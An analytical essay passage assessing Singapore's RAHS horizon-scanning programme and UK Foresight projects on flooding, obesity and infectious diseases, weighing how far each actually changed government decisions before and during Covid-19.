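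The Straits Times' *Singapore: Better early warning system soon* (2008) gave the public a more automated picture of the programme, reporting that artificial intelligence programs would judge whether an issue was important and gaining momentum, then alert policy-makers. As an example, it described a system uncovering China's contaminated milk by noticing a rise in melamine sales to the milk industry and parents' complaints about infants' kidney stones. The scandal had already broken by then, so the newspaper knew which two facts to connect.

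The National Security Coordination Centre, the arm of the Secretariat that led the software's development, wrote in the same year that RAHS was meant to help analysts notice possible surprises two to five years away, not to manage a crisis that had already begun. The Centre added that RAHS was not an automated early warning system, because fully automated ones can produce many false alarms.

There are few published figures on cost and use. The Straits Times wrote of a "multimillion-dollar upgrade" in 2008 but gave no sum. Officials' published numbers cover events, such as the 300 people at that year's RAHS symposium, and do not show how many analysts used the software regularly.

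### Two trials of detection

The best-known trial used SARS. Months after the epidemic ended, Ho and his colleagues tested whether a scanning system could have detected it. Ho wrote in 2014 that they used old newspaper reports and other open sources. According to Harris, they found that a system installed beforehand could have spotted signs of an outbreak two months before the virus reached Singapore. He cites earlier reports of strange lung infections in China as the kind of information analysts could have connected.

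Two months would have been enough time to train hospital staff and buy protective equipment. But the testers already knew the disease, the country and the season, which made the relevant reports much easier to pick out. A fairer test would have given analysts several years of old news without telling them which year contained the epidemic, and counted their false alarms. Harris's account doesn't give a false alarm rate or establish what the health ministry would have done with a warning based on a few foreign newspaper stories.

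The Ministry of Defence ran a different kind of trial, which tested people's judgement. Seven groups of military and intelligence staff worked on a planning task and an intelligence assessment. The experimenters wrote both tasks to lead the groups towards a plausible but wrong answer, and hid weak signals of the right one in the material. They then tried several techniques for getting the groups to reconsider. In Crystal Ball, the experimenter tells a group that its information is correct but its conclusion is wrong, and the group has to find another explanation. In Ritualised Dissent, a spokesperson presents a plan to a rival group, then turns around and listens in silence while its members attack the plan.

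The experimenters, who included Snowden and Chew Lock Pin, a naval officer who later directed RAHS, report in the 2008 volume that people seldom detected the weak signals without such help. They found the techniques useful overall but had not yet worked out which were the most useful. The trial is still better evidence than the SARS exercise because the participants didn't know the answer in advance, and it suggests that simple changes to a meeting can help analysts notice what they would otherwise miss. Both trials ended at detection, before an owner would have had to spend money.

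### The 2012 reorganisation and the struggle for buy-in

In January 2012 RAHS split its Horizon Scanning Centre into the Think Centre and the Solutions Centre. The Think Centre wrote publications on emerging risks and opportunities, while the Solutions Centre trained officials and helped agencies apply foresight to their decisions. A third centre, the Experimentation Centre, dated from 2007 and tested new methods, building the successful ones into the software. Brockmann (2013), in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*, interviewed Chew about the change for a Berlin think tank.

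Much of the work Chew described had little to do with national security. RAHS had worked with the housing board and the Ministry of National Development on public sentiment about housing, and with the Ministry of Education on student-centred meritocracy. With a university institute, it had used "immersive arts" to find out how Singaporeans wanted the government to run the country in 2022. A project with Interpol on cybercrime was closer to the original remit. The Solutions Centre trained 20 to 30 officers at a time in horizon scanning, and a second course taught agencies to write scenarios and stress-test their strategies.

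The founders had wanted RAHS to spread in this way, and Ho had encouraged agencies outside security to experiment with it. The 2008 volume already mentions an education project, tourism scenarios for 2025 and students who used the software to study commodity trading.

Chew's experience suggests another reason for the breadth. He said that getting agencies to commit to foresight was one of his biggest challenges, because many people who agreed that it was useful were "simply too caught up with the here-and-now". He found that it helped to offer an agency a highly relevant project that its managers supported, since they would give staff and money only to work that convinced them. But he saw a danger in relying on managers' support, because many foresight ideas are counter-intuitive and mainstream policy-makers will not back them. He said those ideas needed support from the top leadership.

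This arrangement favours subjects that agencies already care about. A housing board can readily use a study of flat buyers' opinions, but few agencies feel a daily need for a study of a once-in-a-century epidemic. If RAHS had to attract willing partners, it would tend to move from rare disasters towards ordinary policy, whatever its staff thought most important.

As evidence of influence, Chew reports that people arrived at workshops sceptical, tried the methods on their own problems and left convinced. This shows that officials used the work, but he doesn't name a decision that changed. Harris goes further, writing that "armies of civil servants" used RAHS to plan budgets, make economic forecasts and inform immigration policy. Ho, the programme's founder, rejected that description in a letter to The Straits Times and called RAHS a suite of tools that could improve planning if people used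 it intelligently alongside many others. He claimed less for the programme than Harris, a critical journalist, did, and he had no obvious reason to understate its usefulness.

### Whole-of-Government Integrated Risk Management

A government also needs a way to handle risks it has already recognised. RSPRC notes that Singapore developed a framework for this, Whole-of-Government Integrated Risk Management, at about the time it launched RAHS. Ministries assess risks together to see how one problem might set off another. In a pandemic, for example, a closed border could cause both the health ministry's shortage of nurses and the trade ministry's shortage of imported food.

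The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Foresight and Crisis Preparedness* explains the government's reasoning. Central agencies cannot identify risks well on their own, so they need contacts with varied views, at home and abroad, to correct their biases. The joint assessment then helps officials decide which early signs to monitor. On this account the framework and RAHS complement each other, because officials who know which risks worry them can tell the scanners where to look. Scanning's dependence on the assessment can also be a weakness, because if no ministry connects a known danger with a particular group of people, nobody will choose a sign that would show the danger reaching that group.

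### Covid-19

Singapore entered the Covid-19 pandemic with more capacity than many countries. *Limits to Strategic Foresight*, a May 2020 RSIS commentary by Shashi Jayakumar and the former CSF strategist Adrian Kuah, points out that agencies had spent years preparing for infectious diseases and interruptions to the food supply. They had found more sources of imported food and, in 2019, opened the National Centre for Infectious Diseases.

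RAHS probably deserves little credit for this. The commentary doesn't attribute the hospital or the food policy to scanning, and SARS is a simpler explanation for the hospital. The epidemic had killed 33 people in Singapore and badly damaged the economy, which gave the government reason to build infectious-disease wards with or without RAHS. SARS was also a main reason for starting RAHS, so it could have led to both the programme and the hospital without either causing the other. The official history's remark that SARS made Singapore's response to H1N1 influenza more aggressive fits this explanation. A dated RAHS paper in the hospital's planning files would be evidence against it.

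The main failure involved migrant workers' dormitories, where the virus spread quickly through crowded shared rooms in April 2020. Dormitory residents made up most of Singapore's recorded cases that year. Jayakumar and Kuah call this a "lapse" in assessing the magnitude of the risk. The word is apt, because the government could have recognised the risk without detecting a weak signal. It knew where the dormitories were, and it had known since SARS that a new respiratory virus could arrive from abroad. Officials needed to connect these facts and ask how residents could keep away from infected roommates.

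RAHS was meant to help with this kind of connection, and its horizon of two to five years would have left time to act. Stress-testing the pandemic plan against an outbreak in one large dormitory might have been enough. The theme of the July 2017 RAHS symposium was "Black Swans and Black Elephants", according to the McGuinness Institute's page on the event. A black elephant is a rare event with severe effects that everybody knows about and nobody wants to discuss. Crowded dormitories in an epidemic fit this description well, but the government did not prepare them adequately despite being familiar with the idea.

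Jayakumar and Kuah doubt that any scanning system could have foreseen Covid-19, "certainly not in its painful detail". They are probably right, but an office doesn't need to predict a particular virus to find out that a building is dangerous in any epidemic. Their remedy is more useful. They argue that central coordination is efficient but creates a single point of failure, and that any government will tolerate only so many inconvenient findings from its own staff. They recommend a looser network that includes universities, think tanks, charities and "loving critics", whose disagreements over an ambiguous signal would be a reason to investigate it. A charity that visited dormitories would probably have understood the sleeping arrangements better than an analyst reading foreign news.

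### The surveillance objection

The link with Poindexter has led critics to describe RAHS as a form of mass surveillance. The Glass Room's exhibition text *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)* calls it "a nationwide information-collection and analysis initiative". In *The Social Laboratory*, the original Foreign Policy version of his article, Harris reported that Ho would not reveal what information the SARS test had used. Harris thought the government might have collected private communications, financial data and medical records without consent. He also described Singapore's filtering of home internet traffic, its cameras and its passport requirement for buying SIM cards.

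Ho replied in The Straits Times in August 2014, as a former head of the civil service and not in an official statement. He called it "a fantasy" that RAHS was part of a larger system of mass surveillance. He wrote that trawling private databases without consent would have been illegal and that the SARS study had not done it. He also wrote that universities used the software for teaching and that the controls on SIM cards were a legitimate defence against terrorism.

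Ho's account of the SARS study is more credible than Harris's, because Ho took part in the study and Harris was speculating. Harris also gives no evidence that filtered internet traffic or camera footage went into RAHS. But Ho's denial goes further than the programme's own publications support, and Harris was hardly a hostile outsider, since the Singapore International Foundation sponsored his trip and his publisher was working with CSF and Ho on a forum.

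In the 2008 volume, Hoo Tiang Boon, one of its editors, shows how the Ranking Builder could give early warning of people who adopt extremist views without being recruited by a group. The analyst chooses "trip wires" such as a change in personality, greater religious orthodoxy or distance from family. The tool then uses raw surveillance data to score individuals whom the authorities are already tracking. Hoo presents this as a possibility and calls the scores "indicative at best". The chapter shows that people close to the programme saw monitoring individuals as a suitable use, but it is not evidence that anyone used RAHS in this way.

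That use is dangerous even with honest analysts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 people in a population of 100,000 are moving towards violence, and that the trip wires flag nine of them but also 1% of everyone else. The system would produce about 1,000 false suspects along with the nine real ones, and many of the false suspects would simply have become more religious or quarrelled with their parents. Restricting the system to people already under suspicion would improve the ratio, but would make it a tool for investigating suspects, with little to do with foresight.

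Reading public posts raises a milder version of the same concern. Harris wrote that officials wanted to analyse social media to "gauge the nation's mood", including the potential for civil unrest. People who know that their government does this may become more careful about what they write, even if nobody records their names. Early warning of epidemics doesn't require that risk, since by Ho's account the SARS study used newspapers and other open sources.

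### After 2017

It is unclear whether RAHS still operates. The programme was active until at least July 2017, when it held the symposium on black elephants. In 2020, Jayakumar and Kuah mentioned its office as part of the government's foresight apparatus, but in a passage about the reforms of the mid-2000s. They also suggested that the security framework behind the programme was due for another review.

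CSF now does its own scanning. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes how the whole team, including interns, began this year to spend an hour every Monday discussing fringe developments, such as data centres that run on human brain cells. CSF's scanning doesn't show that RAHS has closed, because the two teams worked side by side for years and a security programme has reasons not to publicise its work.

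## UK Foresight projects on flooding and obesity

The evidence on British foresight is better than the evidence on Singapore's, because in early 2008 the unit running the Foresight programme paid outside researchers to find out what had happened to eight of its projects. For *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) interviewed people who had used the work as well as scientists who had produced it. They rated the flooding and obesity projects above the other six. Within a year of each of these two reports, the government published a national strategy that drew on it. The researchers found a specific effect on Treasury decisions only for flooding.

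### From science panels to separate projects

The programme began in 1994 as Technology Foresight, mainly to help decide which science the government should fund. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997) explains that Britain did only about 5% of the world's science, so it had to choose priorities. Fifteen panels of scientists, businesspeople and officials each took a sector, such as chemicals or transport, and considered how its markets and technologies might change over 10 to 20 years. They also had to run a Delphi survey, in which experts rate statements about the future, see how others answered and can then revise their ratings. One statement was that computers would read continuous handwriting with better than 99% accuracy.

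The panels made more than 360 recommendations. The programme cost over £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and the unpaid time of panel members and others was probably worth more. Academics and companies got to know one another better. However, many participants found the survey cumbersome, and the panels made little use of it. The Office of Science and Technology, which ran the programme and later became GO-Science, claimed to have greatly influenced the research councils, which distribute public money for research, citing the large share of their budgets that went to Foresight topics. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology concluded that most of that spending would probably have happened anyway. It also noted that nanotechnology was missing from the priority lists, which seemed to rule out funding for it.

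The Royal Society recommended in 1995 that the government commission an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before repeating the Foresight exercise. A second cycle went ahead with weaker links to innovation policy, and Miles, in *UK Foresight*, describes it as "prematurely terminated". Sir David King, the new chief scientific adviser, replaced the panels with detailed studies of a few subjects, and the new programme started in 2002.

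Georghiou, Keenan and Miles (2010), in *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme*, describe the result as a set of separate, science-based projects reaching across government. They draw on an evaluation by PREST, a research group at the University of Manchester, and question how far the programme has reacted to evaluations at all. Miles also sees a loss in the change. Horizon scanning and similar work spread through government departments with little coordination, and no longer helped to set overall priorities for science. (GO-Science later ran a joint scanning programme with the Cabinet Office, which has ended.)

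The move from panels to projects made Foresight's influence easier to trace. When a panel recommended more research on catalysts, dozens of organisations could respond or ignore it. A project on flood defence has a sponsoring department, so an evaluator can ask the department's officials what they did.

### How a project runs

The chief scientific adviser chooses the subjects of Foresight projects. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) *Foresight projects* page lists five considerations, based on lessons from earlier projects. A project should have a clear customer in government, a reason for GO-Science to lead it, and a need for long-term thinking. The timing should be right, for example because a department is about to write a strategy. The project should also be able to inform a significant policy outcome that somebody could identify afterwards.

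The flooding project began in late 2002. King asked how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion might change in Britain over the next 100 years, and what the best options were for government and business. The team spent four months settling its aims, listing the drivers of flood risk and outlining its scenarios. It then divided the work into four or five packages for academics and consultants, so that each expert review answered part of the same question. Panels of scientists judged how much each driver mattered, and a computer model combined some of their judgements with national maps of rivers, defences and property.

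The flooding report came out in April 2004, after about 18 months of work, and cost around £1 million. It included a summary of about 60 pages, two technical volumes of nearly 400 pages each, and a computer game called FloodRanger. A seven-page action plan listed what departments and other organisations would do next. Foresight staff normally review a project's effects after one year and again after three to five. The later review of the flooding project, the Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011), appeared almost seven years after the report.

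Other projects went less smoothly. Some teams commissioned expert reviews before they had settled on a question, and received essays they could not combine. One lead researcher told Dunleavy and colleagues that about fifteen reviews had played little or no part in the final report. Some modellers never met the scientists who were supposed to apply their models. Departments have trouble finding anything to act on in a pile of unconnected papers, so poor scoping at the start can leave a project with little influence two years later.

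### What the LSE researchers measured

Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler of the LSE Public Policy Group conducted about 50 interviews, ran a web survey and searched the press. For each project they also searched Google once across the whole web, once on government sites and once on university sites. They then sorted the projects into four groups. The Foresight unit, then part of the business department, received their report in May 2008 and at first kept it confidential.

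| Project | Published | Rating by Dunleavy and colleagues | Effects they traced in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tackling Obesities | October 2007 | Major impact in most sectors | A national strategy and an obesity observatory |
| Future Flooding | April 2004 | Major impact in most sectors | A national strategy and some influence on funding |
| Infectious Diseases | April 2006 | Major but uneven impact | Joint work on a handheld device for diagnosing disease |
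| Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs | July 2005 | Major but uneven impact | Many citations, but no specific change |
| Cognitive Systems | April 2002 | Moderate impact in some sectors | Little; the main effect was on research funding |
| Intelligent Infrastructure Systems | January 2006 | Moderate impact in some sectors | Some joint research on transport |
| Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention | June 2004 | Moderate impact in some sectors | Little; it helped to shape a research programme |
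| Exploiting the Electromagnetic Spectrum | April 2004 | Low or uncertain impact | No major effect |

Web searches show who has heard of a report and who cites it, roughly the first two tests of influence, but not whether anyone acted on it. The brain science project ranked third by number of departments mentioning it online, but the interviewers could not find a specific policy it had changed. Local councils mentioned the flooding report about once each, and most seemed to have done little more than put it on their websites.

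Comparisons of citation counts can also mislead. The LSE team found that government websites mentioned the Foresight flooding report far more often than a study of flood defences by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. But the Audit Office had published its study in June 2007, less than a year before the search, while the Foresight report had been available since 2004.

Interviews can show more, because a researcher can check one person's account against another's. A scientist on the transport project said that the Department for Transport had built the project's scenarios into its business planning. The LSE team reported that it could not find anyone at the department to confirm this. Interviewees still had reasons to judge the projects generously, since many had worked on them and some had gained grants or committee seats through them. The survey is the weakest source.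 Most respondents were academic scientists, and the public version of the report has "XX" in a caption where the number of respondents should be. Respondents also ranked charities among the groups that Foresight affected least, but charities came near the top in the web searches.

The team did not compare the eight subjects with similar ones that Foresight had not studied, so it could not estimate how much each project had added. The ratings also count effects on universities, companies and the press, so a project could score well without changing a government decision. The review's criticisms are more credible than its praise, because its client did not want criticism. Nearly four-fifths of survey respondents thought Foresight could do more to sustain its effects after publication, and one interviewee remembered "a fanfare" after which the work "went flat".

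### What the flooding team estimated

The Office of Science and Technology's *Foresight Future Flooding* (2004) covers 2030 to 2100 and defines risk as probability multiplied by consequences. If a street has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do £10 million of damage, its average annual damage is £100,000. On this measure, flooding across Britain cost about £1.4 billion a year. Managing it cost another £800 million, including £320 million for urban drainage.

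The team then asked what would happen if spending and policy stayed as they were while the climate and the economy changed. It did not expect this, since a government facing more floods would probably respond, but the assumption let the team estimate how much a response might be worth.

The four scenarios differed in whether power was mainly international or mainly local and national, and in whether people's values were consumerist or community-minded. The team matched each scenario with a level of greenhouse gas emissions. World Markets was international and consumerist, with fast growth and high emissions. National Enterprise had slower growth and medium-high emissions, Local Stewardship had medium-low emissions, and Global Sustainability had low emissions. By the 2080s, average annual flood damage rose in all four scenarios, by less than £1 billion under Local Stewardship and by around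 £27 billion under World Markets.

World Markets had the highest damage in cash terms, at £27 billion, but its economy had also grown enormously, so it was the scenario in which the country could best afford the damage. As a share of national income, damage was highest under National Enterprise, where the climate changed a good deal and people had less money to deal with it. Under the two community-minded scenarios, the share was lower than in 2004.

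Pairing each social scenario with one emissions scenario also made the results harder to interpret. Two of the officials and experts whom GO-Science's evaluators later consulted complained that several influences on flood risk had changed at once. The scenarios could not show, for instance, how much of the difference between World Markets and Local Stewardship came from the climate and how much from building on flood plains. The team had acknowledged that other combinations were possible but thought four were enough to explore a wide range.

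*Future Flooding* recommended combining engineering with other measures, such as planning rules, which could together cut the worst estimate for river and coastal damage in the 2080s from £20 billion a year to about £2 billion. To hold risk at about its level at the time, investment in river and coastal defences would have to average between £1 billion and £2 billion a year over the following 50 years. The equivalent spending in 2003–04 was about £460 million, less than half the lower figure.

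### Making Space for Water

Floods in 2000 had already alarmed the government. From about 2002, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which sponsored the Foresight project, was consulting experts on what became a national strategy. Elliot Morley, the responsible minister, wrote in a preface to the Foresight report that it would feed into Defra's 20-year strategy, and told Parliament that the government welcomed the report. The consultation paper for the strategy mentioned Foresight in the fourth line of its ministerial foreword. In March 2005 the government published *Making Space for Water*, its strategy for managing flooding and coastal erosion in England.

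Officials told the LSE team that the strategy had taken from the project its general approach of combining many measures, because no single one would be enough. They also mentioned urban drainage, farmland management, buildings that recover easily from flooding, and planning rules. Three or four senior officials independently said that the project had established the scale of investment needed. The work therefore passes the tests of being read and cited.

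It is harder to say whether Foresight changed the strategy. Officials acknowledged that many of these ideas had been "knocking around" for years. One estimated that Foresight was "30 to 40 per cent significant" among the research they had used, and another said that without it the department would have done a less thorough job but would "have eventually got round to it". The Foresight team also used data and software from Defra and the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England. The two had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and many of the same people then helped to write the strategy. To some extent, Foresight added the chief scientific adviser's authority to work Defra had already done.

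Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013) reach a similar conclusion in *From flood science to flood policy*. They found the project's influence "profound", but accept that it helped to legitimise a policy change already under way rather than creating that change. Three of the four authors had worked on the project, so they had reason to claim more for it.

Legitimacy can still affect what a government is willing to do. Sir John Harman, who chaired the Environment Agency in 2004, said that without the project some changes would probably have been "wholly unacceptable to Government". His example was coastal realignment, which means moving defences inland and letting the sea take some land. This is some of the best testimony for any foresight project covered so far, because he was well placed to know and named a specific policy.

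The team also took care not to tell Defra what to do and made no formal recommendations. Some researchers thought Defra had at first tolerated the project rather than supported it, and that the Environment Agency had wanted to do the work itself. One interviewee thought it was "probably a good thing" that Defra's officials believed they were coming up with the ideas themselves. Peter Ho had much the same reason for never claiming credit in Singapore.

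The flooding project did less well on the test of capacity. Serious floods came in the summer of 2007, only three years after the report, which was too soon for large defences to have been built. Some cheaper work was late too. The Foresight team had warned that heavy rain could overwhelm city drains and that the tools for predicting such floods were inadequate. But in 2008 a charity representative told the LSE team that the government had only just begun its consultation on urban drainage. Other interviewees said that councils lacked expertise and sometimes moved their drainage engineers to other jobs.

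### The £800 million

The strongest claim for the flooding project, made by civil servants to the LSE team, is that it partly influenced the Treasury's decision to raise flood funding to £800 million a year. No interviewee thought it was the only cause, but most agreed that it had been important in winning the Treasury's consent. Members of the project team had met Treasury officials two or three times.

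The LSE report gives three inconsistent figures for the increase. Its summary gives £800 million a year, a table shows a rise from £500 million to £800 million a year, and the case study describes an extra £200 million, agreed in 2005, that took the total to £800 million over three years. The last figure must be a mistake, because it works out at about £270 million a year, far less than the government was already spending on river and coastal defences.

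The Treasury's own figures are more reliable. In its 2007 spending review, annual spending on flooding and coastal erosion was to rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11, an increase of a third. (The £800 million in the 2004 report is not comparable, since it included urban drainage.)

The Government Office for Science says that the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase in flood spending to the Foresight project, but the passage it quotes is weaker. The Treasury wrote that the Foresight report had "both highlighted" the growing danger of floods, and that spending would rise "in line with this", which is not the same as "because of this". The word "both" shows that the Treasury had named a second source, which the quotation leaves out. The spending review also came out a few months after the 2007 floods, which would have put pressure on any government to spend more.

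There is still a good case that the project contributed. The Treasury cited it when explaining its own spending, which is rare for a foresight report, and Defra said that it had played "a major role" in the spending review. One official told the LSE team that anyone who asks the Treasury for money without evidence "may as well forget it", and the project's cost estimates supplied that evidence. It remains uncertain how much of the extra £200 million a year the government would have provided anyway after two bad floods in seven years.

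The funding commitment was fragile. Some of those involved had tried and failed to get the Treasury to accept a permanent increase year after year. After the financial crisis, the government cut its spending. An expert the evaluators consulted in 2010 wrote that the project's recommendations on funding "have not been adhered to in the recent funding cuts", but could not say whether the cuts would have been deeper without the project. Defra reported checking its spending plans against Foresight's figures, so officials were still using the project even though funding fell short of its recommendations.

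According to the Royal Geographical Society's *Reducing the human misery and financial cost of future floods*, the government later set aside £2.5 billion to build flood defences between 2015–16 and 2020–21, or about £420 million a year. This isn't directly comparable with the £800 million, which was meant to cover all spending on flood risk, but it is far below the £1 billion to £2 billion a year that the Foresight team had recommended. The Society presents the commitment as following a 2016 parliamentary inquiry, but the funding period began in 2015, so at least some of the money was probably committed before the inquiry.

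The flooding project changed, or at least helped to change, a decision for a single spending period. Its estimates assumed decades of steady investment, but no British government can bind the next one to that.

### Obesity

The obesity project examined how Britain could respond to obesity over the next 40 years. Its team mapped the many causes of weight gain, including diet, activity and the design of towns, and argued that no single measure would solve the problem. The report came out in October 2007. In January 2008 the Department of Health published *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a strategy for the whole of government.

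Lead researchers on the Foresight obesity project also chaired or guided the advisory panels that oversaw the government's obesity strategy, and one academic called the project's report "a strong blueprint" for the strategy. In December 2007 the government created the National Obesity Observatory to collect data and evidence, with about £780,000 a year, and planned to use the Foresight map as its framework. An academic involved doubted that the Observatory would have been possible without the project. The Department of Health's obesity team had also grown to between 30 and 50 people, though officials found it hard to separate Foresight's effect from the general rise in concern about obesity, which had been on the government's agenda for about ten years.

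Decision-makers read the obesity report, the government used it in a strategy, and new staff and an institution followed. Obesity changed little, and a decade later the rate among adults in England was no lower. The LSE team gave the project its top rating only seven months after publication, too early to measure any effect on people's weight, so the rating reflects the report's uptake within government.

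Experts told the team at the time that they expected little to come of the project. It had concluded that obesity needed action across society, but responsibility fell mainly to the Department of Health. Public health specialists said that the department listened most to the National Health Service, doctors' groups and drug companies, and gave prevention low status. One academic thought that the department had "not got its act together on obesity yet".

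This does not prove that the project failed, because obesity might have risen faster without the strategy, and ten years is too short a time to judge a 40-year study. But a foresight unit that counted only citations, strategies and new posts would have rated the obesity project one of its greatest successes.

### Why these two projects reached policy

Each report came out just before a related government strategy. Defra was already consulting when the flooding team began its work, and the Department of Health and the prime minister's office were working on food policy as the obesity project finished, so officials needed the evidence and could use it at once.

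Both teams also had a clear question. The flooding team spent four months on its question before commissioning anything, and an interviewee praised the obesity team for dividing its subject into parts more carefully than earlier projects had. The projects on the electromagnetic spectrum and cognitive systems had broader or more experimental subjects. One scientist on the cognitive systems project said the project would not have been close to policy even if the field had been mature.

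The third advantage was that each project had a government owner with money. Flooding fell within the remit of Defra and the Environment Agency, which could build defences, and obesity within that of the Department of Health. Interviewees described how easily other projects lost their owners. The spectrum project's follow-up had "fallen between the boards". One researcher complained that Foresight staff gave departments a list of responsibilities and told them to "go away and do it". Dunleavy and colleagues therefore recommended keeping 30% to 40% of each project's budget for work after publication.

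Ownership also helps explain why the flooding project had more effect than the obesity project. An owner needs power over the causes of a problem as well as a budget. The Environment Agency could build flood walls and estimate roughly how much damage each extra pound would prevent. The Department of Health could hire staff and collect data, but it did not control what food companies sold or how councils laid out their streets.

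Eight projects are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. The conditions also make it hard to tell how much a project contributed, since a department that was already writing a strategy might have acted anyway.

GO-Science now selects for these conditions by asking whether a project has a customer and whether a strategy is coming. This is a sensible way to avoid unread reports, but some outside consultants the LSE team interviewed already thought Foresight was too cautious, and the criteria make it harder to choose a subject that is on no department's agenda.

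## UK warnings on pandemics and rare, severe risks before Covid-19

The infectious diseases project had a sponsoring department that wanted the work, which was one of the advantages that had helped Foresight's flooding team. But the sponsor was Defra, which looks after animal and plant health, and the worst danger in the report was to people. The report appeared in April 2006, almost 14 years before Covid-19 reached Britain. In about 2011, GO-Science published a second warning, the Blackett review of high-impact, low-probability risks, which dealt with how government assesses rare disasters of any kind. Both reports, which the pandemic later tested, were closer to the work of a catastrophic-risk office than the studies of flooding and obesity.

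### What the 2006 project asked and recommended

Sir David King wanted to know how the threat of infectious disease to people, animals and plants might change over the next 10 to 25 years, and how new systems for detecting, identifying and monitoring disease could help. More than 300 experts from nearly 30 countries took part in the Foresight project, according to its executive summary, *Infectious Diseases* (2006). They compared Britain with sub-Saharan Africa, and about 40 Chinese experts considered how changes in China might affect disease there.

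The experts judged the risks to people, animals and plants in Britain and in Africa. In five of these six categories, they saw a high risk of new diseases arriving from other species, according to Innogen's *Foresight project*, a summary by the Edinburgh research centre that ran the analysis. They thought changes in the sources of disease mattered much more than changes in the pathways by which it spreads.

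Scientists were finding one or two new human pathogens a year, most of them from animals, and nobody could predict which would cause a major epidemic. Policies therefore had to be flexible enough to deal with diseases not yet identified. The team listed eight classes of disease to watch, including new species and variants, diseases that cross from animals to people, and acute respiratory infections. The Chinese experts expected animal-to-human diseases to become more common in their country unless it took countermeasures. In rich countries, the team wrote, a major epidemic could reach a "tipping point" at which it compromised essential services and business.

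The team then studied four kinds of technology: software to spot outbreaks in large amounts of data, laboratory work on the genes of new pathogens, hand-held devices for testing individuals, and rapid, non-invasive screening at places such as airports.

Short "pen-pictures" illustrated what the new systems might achieve. In one, a new influenza emerges in 2025 and the systems cut British deaths tenfold. In another, SARS returns in 2015 and a new test saves £230 million in healthcare costs in a single city. The team called these examples purely hypothetical. Each assumed that the technology already existed and that effective control measures accompanied it, so the examples estimated the benefits of success. Unlike the flooding scenarios, they could not show how existing policy would perform, for instance if an epidemic began before the technology was available.

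The recommendations were mostly questions for policy-makers, such as whether governments should manage disease more proactively and whether the world needed a new surveillance infrastructure. The team said it offered "signposts" and could not give detailed answers for so many diseases and countries. Its most practical point was that detection is useful only when it leads to an effective response, such as starting commercial vaccine production as soon as an outbreak is detected.

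### What it had achieved by 2008

Dunleavy and colleagues gave the project an uneven rating because it did well in government, moderately in universities and poorly in the mainstream press. Officials praised it for bringing together people working on plant, animal and human disease. Its main product was the Biochip, which the LSE team described as a new handheld device for diagnosing plant and animal diseases in the field.

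That description seems to be wrong. Foresight's *Detection and Identification of Infectious Diseases Project*, the one-year review published in 2007, describes the Biochip as a microarray, a chip carrying many fragments of known genetic material. Viral material in a sample sticks to the matching fragments, so one test can look for hundreds of viruses. Hand-held devices were a separate strand of the project. The confusion may have arisen because the 2006 summary called the planned chip portable.

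There is good evidence that the project led to the chip. The laboratories that developed it formed their consortium while working on the project, and Defra promised the money in the action plan published with the report. The plan named the lead laboratory, the funder and the product. By contrast, the Department of Health promised to consider the findings when developing policy in relevant areas. In a review a year later, it reported that several advisory committees had received the report and that one, on hepatitis, had used the report's approach to identify two areas of concern. The Home Office "remains interested", according to the same review.

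Some of the progress the review reported began before the project could have caused it. The review mentions a group of officials and scientists who assess infections that might pass between animals and people, but by its own account, the group has met since February 2004, seven months before the project's first scoping event. The review also lists £2 million that the Medical Research Council awarded in 2005 for a centre to model outbreaks, run by Imperial College and the Health Protection Agency.

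### From 2008 to the testing shortage of 2020

The next review, the Government Office for Science's *Foresight Report*, covers the period to March 2011. Joe Brownlie, one of the project's lead experts, wrote it after consulting others involved, so its praise deserves some caution. It reports that the Biochip could by then detect 1,132 viruses from 40 families.

Hand-held tests had also attracted funding. In October 2008 the Technology Strategy Board, the government's innovation agency, launched a programme on detecting infectious agents. It planned to invest up to £50 million over five years, and the Department of Health was to add £1 million a year. The first competition funded 26 feasibility studies. The Board credited Foresight in its brochure's account of the programme's background, and Brownlie thought that Foresight had played a pivotal role by bringing the Board together with diagnostics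 companies. This is a second example of a changed decision, although £50 million was the maximum and the review doesn't give the amount spent.

Other proposals had stalled. In January 2007 Foresight held a workshop on a national disease observatory to detect outbreaks and coordinate Britain's response, and it later circulated a draft proposal to departments. Brownlie did not list an observatory among the achievements he reported four years later. He also found that joint work across human, animal and plant health had gone less far than the team had hoped. There was little money for it, and plants had largely dropped out. The clearest new institution to come out of the project was the Southern African Centre for Infectious Disease Surveillance, set up with funding from the Wellcome Trust and the Rockefeller Foundation.

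The project formally ended with its 2011 review, so Foresight's published record of its effects stops nearly nine years before Covid-19. Evidence of any later effects would have to come from the files of laboratories, companies or the health department.

In mid-March 2020 Britain's public laboratories could process only a few thousand coronavirus tests a day, and the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital. It then set up several very large laboratories, using some machines borrowed from universities. There is no evidence linking the 2006 project to these laboratories. The Covid-19 Inquiry has published the project's summary among its exhibits, but that doesn't show anyone consulted it in 2020.

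The Biochip would not have solved the problem anyway. It was designed to search one sample for many viruses, which helps when an animal or a patient has an unexplained illness. In 2020 Chinese scientists had already identified the virus and published its genetic sequence. British laboratories had to test a huge number of samples for that one virus, which takes machines, chemicals, staff and a system for moving swabs around the country.

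The rapid tests that the government bought in large numbers from autumn 2020 are closest to what the team had imagined. People could test themselves at home, as the 2006 report had expected them to do for other infections. But the first mass supply came from a foreign manufacturer, and no link can be shown between that supply and the Technology Strategy Board's programme. The team was right that such tests would be useful, but this does not show that its work gave Britain the ability to make them.

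Imperial College's modelling centre is the best example of earlier investment that mattered in the pandemic. Its researchers' work helped to persuade ministers to impose a lockdown in March 2020. However, the Medical Research Council funded the centre before the Foresight report came out, so the Foresight project could at most have influenced that decision through its early discussions.

### The Blackett review

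Blackett reviews, named after the physicist Patrick Blackett, are short inquiries in which the chief scientific adviser gathers outside experts to answer a technical question for government. The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office asked for this one, and Sir John Beddington, King's successor, led it. It examined how government could reduce the chance of being surprised by unlikely but very harmful events.

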